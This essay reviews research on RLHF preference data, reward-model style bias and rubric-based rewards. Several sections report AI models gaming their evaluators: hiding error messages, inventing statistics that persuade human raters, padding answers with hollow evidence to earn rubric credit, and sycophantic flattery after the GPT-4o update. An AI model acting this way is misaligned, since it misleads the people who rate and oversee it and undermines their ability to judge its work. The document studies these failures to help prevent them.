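*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers have neglected the last possibility. Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. Philip Converse found in 1964 that, on many policy issues, many respondents gave almost unrelated answers at different times. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so a small change in wording can reverse it.

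Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both patterns in PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the replies from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases where someone had scored identical replies at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference and 14 a preference made up on the spot. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common the problem is.

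In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. That figure comes from only three pairs of requests. The researchers leave open whether unstable preferences matter as much for factual judgements, where a rater can consult evidence.

Developers can check whether raters answer consistently by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating about 5% would already provide some information. They point out that this can't detect raters who consistently interpret a word differently from others, which requires comparing groups of raters or interviewing them. Letting raters answer "I can't tell" should also help, since the distribution of survey answers changes dramatically when people can say they don't know.

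A rater can also consistently prefer a false answer. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 PRISM participants wrote about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted every side of an issue, others wanted expert consensus or peer-reviewed findings, and a few wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect.

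The researchers also fact-checked a random sample of 50 PRISM conversations. Twelve contained factual claims by the chatbot, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the reply with the most mistakes. Another user, who wanted to know whether COVID vaccines were safe, dismissed accurate replies as propaganda. These cases are too few to show how often this happens. But the vaccine user might well have given the same rating a month later, and a consistency test would then have counted it as a genuine preference.

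### Combining the ratings

Majority vote works well when raters are usually right and make different mistakes. If each of three raters is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Participants in the debate sessions were right 63.2% of the time before hearing any arguments. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three such raters would be right 69% of the time, almost as often as one rater who had watched a debate. But errors aren't independent when raters share a false belief. If only 40% of raters are right about a claim, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that figure further.

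Expert panels are less likely than the public to share a popular misconception, and the researchers on SciArena usually agreed with each other about which answer was better. On vaccines and autism, a developer should have an expert panel, not the public, judge the facts. But experts cost more, and a small panel can reproduce the views of whoever chose it. On the minimum wage, a panel should include economists from both sides. They may never agree on the size of the effect, but they can probably agree when an answer misreports a study or leaves out an important one.

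Recording how raters split preserves information that a majority vote discards. If six of ten raters prefer Answer A, the formula that converts scores into choice probabilities fits best when A scores ln(6/4), or about 0.41, higher than the other answer. If the developer reduces the ten ratings to "A is better", the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the reward model towards certainty. Nakano and colleagues kept a little of this information by treating a tie as a 50% preference for each answer. A 60% label still doesn't show whether everyone leaned slightly towards A or two camps disagreed completely, so a developer should also store the individual ratings and the reasons for them.

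Another approach is to require agreement between people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the system that adds context to misleading posts on the social network X, does this with a model of how each user will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generous the user's ratings are, and i_n is how helpful the note is. f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm works out from past ratings. If only users on one side of that scale like a note, f_u × f_n accounts for its high ratings and i_n stays low. X shows a note as helpful only if i_n is high enough.

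In the invented example below, ten raters each decide whether an answer represents the evidence fairly. Six of them doubted at the start that minimum wages reduce employment.

| Answer | Doubters who approve | Believers who approve | Total | Lower of the two groups' approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, a flat "No" | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 6 | 0% |
| A flat "Yes" | 0 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 | 0% |
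| Answer B | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 5 | 50% |

Counting approvals favours Answer A because more raters already agreed with its side, while scoring each answer by its approval in the less satisfied group favours Answer B. That second rule would fail on vaccines, where people who regard accurate information as propaganda could block a correct answer. It could also reward an answer too vague for anyone to object to. Agreement across groups is therefore most useful where experts are divided, and only after raters have checked that the answer makes definite claims and supports them.

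### AI judges

Language models can rate far more answers than people can, and they did well in the debate study. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the COVID-19 claims after a debate, and it was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as the human participants. Accuracy rose to 77.3% when they gave it personas that matched the participants' ages, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and to 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona. It isn't clear why personas helped. GPT-4o also played the debaters, and it may have known the accepted answer to some claims from its training, which wouldn't help it on a question that is still open.

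GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer models still made mistakes in the ConflictScore tests, sometimes reporting a conflict in cases labelled as having none. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 favoured its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. A developer who uses one model both to write and to judge answers could therefore reinforce that model's tendencies. Ghafouri and colleagues say that AI judges can also inherit flaws from the human ratings they are based on.

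An AI system may be more useful for challenging a rater's judgment than for replacing the rater. It can search for studies that contradict an answer and show them to the rater, who can open each one and decide whether it matters. The system would only need to find relevant evidence, not be right about the minimum wage, and a rater can recognise an irrelevant study more easily than think of a missing one.

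Models given personas also cannot replace the opposing groups in a vote. After a debate, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the human participant 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. A developer still has to ask vaccine sceptics whether they would accept an answer.

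## How should preference data be built so that a reward model learns evidence and not style?

Even with carefully chosen raters, a reward model usually learns from one label per pair of answers. The two answers may differ in evidence, length, tone and layout at once, and the label doesn't show which difference decided the rater's choice. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) raised this problem for long answers, where one answer can have several kinds of fault.

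Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose a reward model looks at only two features, evidence and polish:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w_e d_e + w_p d_p)

Here d_e and d_p are A's lead over B in evidence and in polish, and w_e and w_p are the weights the model learns. Suppose also that in every training pair one answer leads by one unit on both features, and that raters choose that answer 80% of the time. Any two weights that add up to ln(80/20), or about 1.39, reproduce that rate exactly, so a model that puts all its weight on evidence fits the data as well as one that puts it all on polish.

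A reward model that rewards evidence and one that rewards polish disagree when a plain answer has better evidence than a polished one. The first gives the plain answer an 80% chance of winning, and the second gives it 20%. To tell the two models apart, a developer needs pairs in which the answer with better evidence isn't also the more polished one.

### How far reward models follow style

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of this kind to measure five features of model answers: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each to add more of the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so any traces that rewriting leaves should appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

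The researchers calculated two rates over the N pairs for each feature:

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

For pair i, mᵢ is 1 if the reward model gives the higher score to the answer with more of the feature, and hᵢ is 1 if most people prefer that answer. Otherwise they are 0. Skew is how often the model favours the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. Miscalibration here does not mean a mismatch between confidence and truth. The reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did, but their miscalibration was 40.6%, so models and people often favoured flattery in different pairs.

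Four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The models chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, so they were roughly indifferent to jargon while people disliked it. The models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Across the five features, miscalibration averaged 39.4%.

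Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that the features' average correlation with the choices was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so a reward model can be more biased than the people it is meant to stand in for. The training data may be part of the reason. When only one answer in a training pair was structured, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. But different people judged the rewritten pairs, so some of the gap between people and the reward model may come from differences between the two groups.

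The rewrites also changed the answers' content, not just their style. In the paper's example, the longer answer about exercise adds claims about cortisol and 30 minutes of daily activity. A vague answer contains less information than a specific one, so people who reject the vague answer are judging content.

To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and kept that answer labeled as rejected. Using 500 to 1,000 of these counterexamples per feature cut average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% and left scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, almost unchanged. Most of the improvement came from two features.

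| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. That is plausible, because the feature was in the losing answer in every counterexample. A reward model trained on these examples can learn to penalize lists instead of ignoring them.

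### Pairs that should tie

A tie label avoids this. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combined two sorts of artificial pair. In one, a language model made an answer better or worse in a single real quality, such as accuracy, and the better version won. In the other, neither answer deserved to win. The loss for a tie is

−½ [ln sigmoid(Δ) + ln sigmoid(−Δ)]

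where Δ is the gap between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero, and rises to 0.81 for a gap of 1 and 1.13 for a gap of 2. The reward model pays for preferring either answer.

The simplest way to make a tie is to paraphrase an answer, but a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. Srivastava and colleagues got their best RewardBench results by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. For example, two answers about the minimum wage are equally useless to someone who asked how vaccines work, even if one is better written.

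With one base model, the full method raised RewardBench accuracy from 79.1% to 85.5%. Every version with ties did better than the version without them. On the hardest chat questions, however, an earlier method did better (69.2% against 65.8%). The tests covered chat, safety and reasoning, but not contested claims.

### Three pairs about the minimum wage

For contested claims, a developer needs pairs of answers that differ only in polish, pairs that differ only in evidence, and pairs in which the answer with better evidence is less polished. The example answers below all address whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. They are invented, but the accurate figures in them come from studies described earlier.

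In a **style pair**, the claims are the same and the polish differs:

> **Plain.** Most US studies of moderate minimum wage increases find job losses, usually small ones. Estimates for California's $20 fast-food minimum conflict.

> **Polished.** Most US studies find that employment usually falls slightly when the minimum wage rises moderately. Estimates conflict for California's increase to $20 an hour for fast-food workers.

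The label is a tie. Both versions have to be clear and express the same confidence. Changing "usually" to "always" would change the claim.

In an **evidence pair**, the wording is the same and the evidence differs:

> **Accurate.** After California set a $20 minimum wage for fast food, one study estimated that jobs fell by 3.5%. Another estimated a fall of 0.3% to 1.3%.

> **Inaccurate.** After California set a $20 minimum wage for fast food, one study estimated that jobs fell by 3.5%, and another estimated a fall of 3.3% to 4.3%.

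The accurate answer wins. The altered figures hide a disagreement between Clemens and colleagues and Dube, and nothing in the style gives this away.

In a **trade-off pair**, the plainer answer has better support:

> **Plain.** The answer is probably yes, a little. In one collection of 70 US studies, 79% of the main estimates were negative. In another collection, the typical loss was small.

> **Polished.** No. For decades, economists warned that higher wages would empty restaurant kitchens, and for decades the kitchens stayed full. Better-paid workers stay longer, employers spend less on training, and everyone comes out ahead.

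The plain answer wins. The table shows what each pair does to the weights in the two-feature model.

| Pair | Difference in evidence | Difference in polish | Label | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | None | One answer leads | Tie | Pushes w_p towards 0 |
| Evidence | One answer leads | None | Better evidence wins | Pushes w_e above 0 |
| Trade-off | Plain answer leads | Polished answer leads | Plain answer wins | Pushes w_e above w_p |

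Style pairs and evidence pairs would be enough if a reward model learned only two features. Real reward models learn many more, and they also train on ordinary pairs in which the more polished answer is often preferred, so it is worth including pairs in which a less polished answer is preferred because its evidence is better.

The developer should label each pair according to how it was built, not by a new vote. If raters chose the accurate answer in only 60% of evidence pairs, the evidence weight w_e in the two-feature model would be ln(60/40), or 0.41, leaving 0.98 of the original 1.39 for polish. The reward model would separate the two features correctly but still reward polish more than evidence, because the raters did.

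This gives the developer a lot of power, so the labels should depend on facts that economists on both sides would accept, such as what a study reported. The set also needs polished answers that wrongly conclude "Yes", or the reward model may learn to penalize "No". The polished answer should have the better evidence in some pairs, or the model may learn to score clumsy writing higher.

A reward model can't learn much from an evidence pair unless its training includes the sources. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues trained reward models on 4,000 pairs in which the winning answer was relevant and agreed with the documents supplied. On a test of answers based on documents, these models were right 70% to 75% of the time. The best of four existing general-purpose reward models of the same kind reached 59.7%, although two of the four were trained on 2.4 million pairs. When the documents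 were left out of training, the *RAGferee* models' accuracy fell to between 52% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In about a tenth of the preference pairs, the documents didn't answer the question, and the preferred reply said so. On test questions like these, the general-purpose reward models ranked the honest reply higher only 8% to 31% of the time, compared with 66% to 83% for the new models. Preference data on contested claims needs similar pairs, in which the sources don't settle the question and the better answer acknowledges that.

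### Separate rewards for separate qualities

A developer can ask raters for more than one label instead of building special pairs. Wu and colleagues had workers mark irrelevant or repetitive passages, factual errors and missing information, and trained a separate reward model on each. They then added the three rewards, with weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers.

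The completeness model predicted workers' judgments of which answer was more complete 70.9% of the time, while a model trained on overall preferences predicted those preferences only 57.2% of the time. People also agreed more often about particular errors than about which answer was better overall.

The language model trained on separate rewards made fewer factual errors than one trained on overall preferences. When workers compared whole answers, they preferred its answers in 30.5% of 200 cases and the other model's in 24.5%, a gap that could be due to chance. The experiments used a small model from before 2023, and workers checked facts against passages that supplied the answer.

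The rewards also conflicted. Without the relevance reward, answers became about three quarters longer as the model copied from its sources. Without the factual reward, the model answered more directly but made up more information. A developer who gives separate rewards for the six criteria of a good answer still has to decide, for example, how much brevity to give up for a fuller account of disagreement.

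### Rubrics, good and bad

A rubric extends the same idea to criteria written for one question. In the usual formula, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives it, a judge marks each criterion as met (s = 1) or not (s = 0), and the reward is

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

where w_k is the weight of criterion k. "Reports that estimates for California's $20 minimum conflict" would be a useful criterion for the minimum-wage question. "Discusses the evidence thoughtfully" would not, because almost any answer could pass.

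Bad criteria can make a judge perform worse than it would with none. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) found this on pairs in which the better answer was the less polished one, similar to the trade-off pair. The judges were two small language models trained to choose between answers, and they wrote their own rubrics. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in performance with GPT-4o on difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

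| Judge | No rubric | Poor rubric | Good rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B (Kawabata and Sugawara) | 50.3% | 39.6% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (Kawabata and Sugawara) | 61.0% | 49.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o (Shen and colleagues) | 55.6% | 42.9% | 73.3% |

The figures for the two smaller judges partly reflect how Kawabata and Sugawara defined quality. GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the better answer from the worse one, so rubrics that pointed to the wrong answer were likely to count as poor. Rubrics picked at random made little difference.

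The result for GPT-4o doesn't have this problem. It wrote the poor rubrics from the question alone. When it also saw sample answers, accuracy rose to 66.8%. Shen and colleagues then split any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers met, dropped criteria that overlapped or favoured a weaker model's answers, and gave less weight to criteria that tended to agree with each other. These changes raised accuracy to 73.3%.

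The rule about weaker models is risky for contested claims. If the stronger model also writes more smoothly, the rule could keep criteria that reward smoothness and discard a criterion that a plain answer meets. Kawabata and Sugawara instead trained the judge to ignore any rubric it decided was misleading. On the full version of their test, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from 81.3% to 87.8%, but Tulu3-8B's only from 64.9% to 65.6%.

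### Training confidence claim by claim

Evidence should also affect how confidently an answer states each claim. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a language model to write its answer as a list of atomic claims with a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each. An automatic checker compared the claims with search results. Another model then changed the confidence scores to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. The original and corrected lists formed a preference pair that differed only in confidence, so the label could not reflect anything else.

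In a later stage, the researchers rewarded the model for correct claims but did not apply that reward to the words and numbers that expressed confidence. When they had tried training correctness and confidence together, about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9, because most claims were becoming correct and high confidence was an easy way to score well.

With the stages kept apart, the share of correct claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9% in biographies and from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. Liu and Wang judged confidence mainly by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. AUROC rose from 0.591 to 0.669 on LongFact but fell from 0.691 to 0.676 on biographies.

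The method suits contested claims in one respect, because a claim with inconclusive evidence gets a middling confidence. But the later stage gives each claim 0.4 if it is correct and −0.6 if it isn't, so a claim with probability p of passing the check scores p − 0.6 on average. A model can therefore gain by leaving out any claim with less than a 60% chance of passing. "The $20 minimum cut fast-food jobs" might well fall below 60%, and the answer would then omit the most disputed part of the question. "Estimates of the effect of the $20 minimum conflict" would pass, provided the checker recognises a conflict between sources.

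### Learning the look of evidence

All these methods share a weakness. A model can learn what claim-level analysis looks like, with its hedges, headings and citations, without doing any analysis:

> **Hollow analysis.** The strength of the evidence varies by claim. *Moderate increases:* Neumark and Shirley reviewed 70 studies, which bear directly on employment. *Large increases:* Clemens and colleagues and Dube each studied California's $20 minimum wage, though readers should treat any single estimate with caution.

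Nobody could learn from this whether any study found job losses, but a rubric judge might still give it credit. Fan and Yoon (2026) found this problem with medical questions in *MetaRubric*. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that met it, but left the generic statements. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had before, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini in 69.8%.

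The problem remains even with a better judge if the rubric mostly gives credit for including things. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with a fairly accurate judge and compared it with the original model. With the rubrics, three leading models chose the trained model over the original on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, they chose the original on 78.4%. After training, completeness was 1.07 points higher and factual correctness was 0.85 points lower on a seven-point scale.

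In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, including disclaimers that a model can add to any answer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content. The researchers didn't test whether this imbalance caused the decline, but a criterion such as "cites at least three studies" could easily reward the hollow analysis.

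Several kinds of pair would show whether a reward model has learned only the look of evidence.

| Pair | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted findings | Reports what each study found | Keeps the headings, hedges and study names but not the findings |
| Swapped citations | Credits the 3.5% estimate to Clemens and colleagues | Credits it to Neumark and Shirley |
| Moved hedges | Is sure that thirty states raised their minimum wage and unsure about the $20 minimum | Has the same number of hedges, but on the wrong claims |
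| Reversed format | Answer B as a plain paragraph | Answer A under headings, with bullet points |

A reward model that counts hedges or citations would give both answers about the same score when citations are swapped or hedges are moved, and would score the worse answer higher in the reversed-format pair. For deleted findings, Fan and Yoon's control is worth copying. They also removed the generic statements while leaving the required content in place, and the judges still gave 93.1% and 95.0% of their original awards. A good reward model should lower its score sharply when findings are deleted, but hardly change it when only generic statements are.

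Fan and Yoon also changed the reward. Their judge gives an answer three scores on each criterion, for whether it satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so if the hollow analysis got 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, it would earn 0.1. But the same judge gives all three scores, so it could make the same mistake in each.

For most of their tasks, they therefore added a check that doesn't depend on the judge. A small model reads only the answer, then takes a multiple-choice quiz on facts the answer should contain. On the minimum wage, one question could be whether the two California studies agree, which the small model couldn't tell from the hollow analysis. Without the quiz, the rest of the method raised accuracy on questions about medical abstracts by 6 to 20 points over ordinary rubric training, although the best of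 the other training algorithms they tried came within two points of it.

A developer should keep some of these pairs out of training. A reward model trained on thousands of hollow analyses may learn to recognize them by traces of how they were made, such as naming studies but giving no percentages. The held-back pairs should therefore include hollow analyses that are full of numbers.

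## Does training on ratings make models more accurate or only more convincing?

If a reward model scores hollow and real analyses the same, training on that score won't favour the real ones. The result depends on which faults the evaluators can see.

### How blind spots shape an answer

The training algorithm uses only the score, so an error that evaluators can't see doesn't lower it. If the error also makes the answer more impressive, as an invented statistic might, the model will learn to write more answers like it, even if nobody intended that.

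Suppose an impressive false claim raises an answer's score by b when the rater misses the falsehood and lowers it by c when the rater catches it. If raters catch a share d of such claims, the average change in score is

(1 − d)b − dc

A false claim raises a model's expected rating unless the penalty when raters catch it is more than (1 − d)/d times the gain when they miss it, where d is the share of false claims they catch. If raters catch half of the false claims, the penalty only has to exceed the gain. If they catch one in ten, it has to be more than nine times the gain. One in ten may be realistic, since in the study by Hosking and colleagues, raters marked factual errors in assertive answers about a tenth as often as the researchers found them.

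Training can also magnify a small bias. With β again as the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, ideal training multiplies the original odds of writing A instead of B by

exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

If 60% of raters prefer A, the reward gap is about 0.41. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by about 58, so a model that wrote both answers equally often before training would write A 98% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification and treats sycophancy as a feature of the preference data rather than a failure of the reward model. The analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which real training only approximates.

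The same arithmetic applies if 60% of raters prefer the more accurate answer, so raters don't have to be right every time. Scattered mistakes largely cancel out, but mistakes that consistently favour one feature teach the model to produce that feature.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues modelled raters who see only part of what a system did. Each rater forms a belief about the hidden part and prefers whichever behaviour seems better given that belief. Training then maximises how good the behaviour looks to the rater. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A rater who sees no error message and assumes all went well will reward the assistant for hiding a failure.

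Under simplifying assumptions, Lang and colleagues proved that if training on ratings fails to produce the best behaviour, at least one of two faults must appear. In "deceptive inflation", the model's work looks better than it is. In "overjustification", the model gives up some real value to make a good impression. An answer about the minimum wage could show the first fault by inventing an estimate, and the second by adding pages of unnecessary citations.

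### An experiment with human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about each, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote programs to solve coding problems.

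For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a task-specific reward model, based on people's judgments of similar arguments. They trained another with a general reward model, based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with only two or three simple tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

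People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in answers approved | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
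|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training. Raters approved more answers in all three cases, but the models' correctness hardly changed. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance.

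On a question about the effect of moving research funds to open-access journals, the model gave a vague argument for the wrong answer before training. After training, it defended the same answer with invented statistics, which the rater cited as a reason to agree. Trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read. One of these programs passed all the tests that its raters wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the official tests.

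Raters spent at least as much time on the later answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests the imperfect rewards caused the problem.

### The reanalysis

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, examined the study's code and found two serious faults in the reading task. During training, the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 88.6% of the shortened training passages as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. The reward model was also given only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the passage.

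The language model therefore usually had to guess, and the reward model couldn't distinguish correct guesses from incorrect ones, so training could improve almost nothing except how persuasively the model argued. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passage. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had Llama 3.1 reason before answering and told the reward model to distrust any quotation that didn't match the passage word for word. Another run kept the new model and instructions, but again cut the passage for the language model and hid it from the reward model.

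| Access to the passage | Language model and instructions | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cut for the language model, hidden from the reward model | Original | Reward rose and accuracy fell slightly |
| Cut for the language model, hidden from the reward model | New | Accuracy stayed close to chance, but didn't fall as reward rose |
| Full passage for both | New | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |

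The last two rows differ only in access to the passage, so the passage explains most of the final accuracy. The first two rows suggest that the original decline also depended on the older model or its instructions. Chandna and colleagues had too little computing power to test the effects of the model and the instructions separately.

They didn't repeat the human study or retest the task-specific reward model. A model that is right 72% of the time is still wrong on more than a quarter of the questions, and nobody has measured whether those wrong answers became more convincing. They also didn't retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions. It had also limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code.

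Members of the original team defended the design in a reply to Chandna and colleagues. They had hidden the passage from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long document, and had never rewarded deception directly. They pointed out that common training software also shortens texts.

The first point is reasonable, since many raters do judge answers without reading the sources. But the original paper described its method as standard and didn't mention the missing text. Imitating hurried raters also doesn't require hiding most of the passage from the model that answers. The experiment is good evidence of what can happen when neither model has the information it needs, but it is weak evidence about ordinary training.

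Both sides accept that training on flawed human feedback can reward misleading answers, but they disagree about how much we can infer from this study about how often that happens by accident.

The reanalysis strengthens the case for giving reward models the sources for contested claims, and it shows that the language model needs them too. Human raters also need time to read the sources or a pointer to the right page. The raters in the original experiment had the full passage, but few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes.

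Economic studies don't settle the minimum wage question the way a passage settles a reading test question, so access to the evidence will help evaluators less. They can check what each study found, but they still have to judge what the studies show together.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Paid raters can receive sources and instructions. Users who press a thumbs-up button usually judge a reply to their own question, often about their own ideas, and nobody asks them to check the reply.

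In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

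OpenAI's usual checks before release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. Their response was unlikely to reveal the fault, because users' approval had also been part of the training signal.

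In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release.

OpenAI didn't publish separate results for each change, so it's uncertain how much the thumbs-up data contributed. It also didn't report whether the update made factual answers less accurate. But on contested claims, a model trained on such ratings could learn to tell each user what they want to hear. Someone who believes that minimum wages don't eliminate jobs may give Answer A a thumbs-up because it agrees with them, and someone who believes they do may give a flat "Yes" a thumbs-up for the same reason.

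### Persuasion by weight of facts

Evidence can itself become a way to win approval. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The experiments covered 707 positions, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

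Each model received one of eight sets of instructions. Instructions to present facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. They also worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Across the eight sets, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

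The extra claims were often less accurate. When instructed to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Assuming 25 and 10 claims, that is nearly ten false claims per conversation instead of about two, and roughly twice as many true ones. A language model with web search judged accuracy, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers in a sample.

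Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With two open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and added about one claim per conversation, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. The loss was small, but it came from selecting replies for persuasiveness without checking whether they were true.

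The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, inaccurate claims weren't associated with greater persuasion once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. Making more claims probably led the models to make more false ones, perhaps because they ran out of facts they could state reliably.

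The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would produce a shift of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setting. Conversations with those settings contained about 22 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of about six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

These models were instructed to persuade, and many of the political positions involved values as well as facts. The experiments measured changes of opinion, not ratings of answers, so they don't show that ordinary preference training has the same effect. But they do show a danger for any rubric that rewards visible evidence. If raters give a point for every specific claim without checking it, the 25-claim conversation gets 15 more points than the 10-claim one.

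Checking every claim may not be enough to reverse that order. If raters give one point for a true claim and none for a false one, the longer conversation still scores higher, 15.5 to 7.8. It scores lower only if they deduct slightly more for each false claim than they give for a true one. Scoring the share of claims that are true avoids this problem, provided the rubric also measures coverage.

A rater with little time could check three claims chosen at random. This would find at least one false claim in about three quarters of the longer conversations and a little over half of the shorter ones. Random choice matters because a model could learn to be accurate only on the claims that raters usually check.

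### When ratings improve accuracy

Training on ratings is most likely to make a model more accurate under the conditions in the table. When those conditions don't hold, it may mostly make the model more convincing.

| Condition | Support for it |
|---|---|
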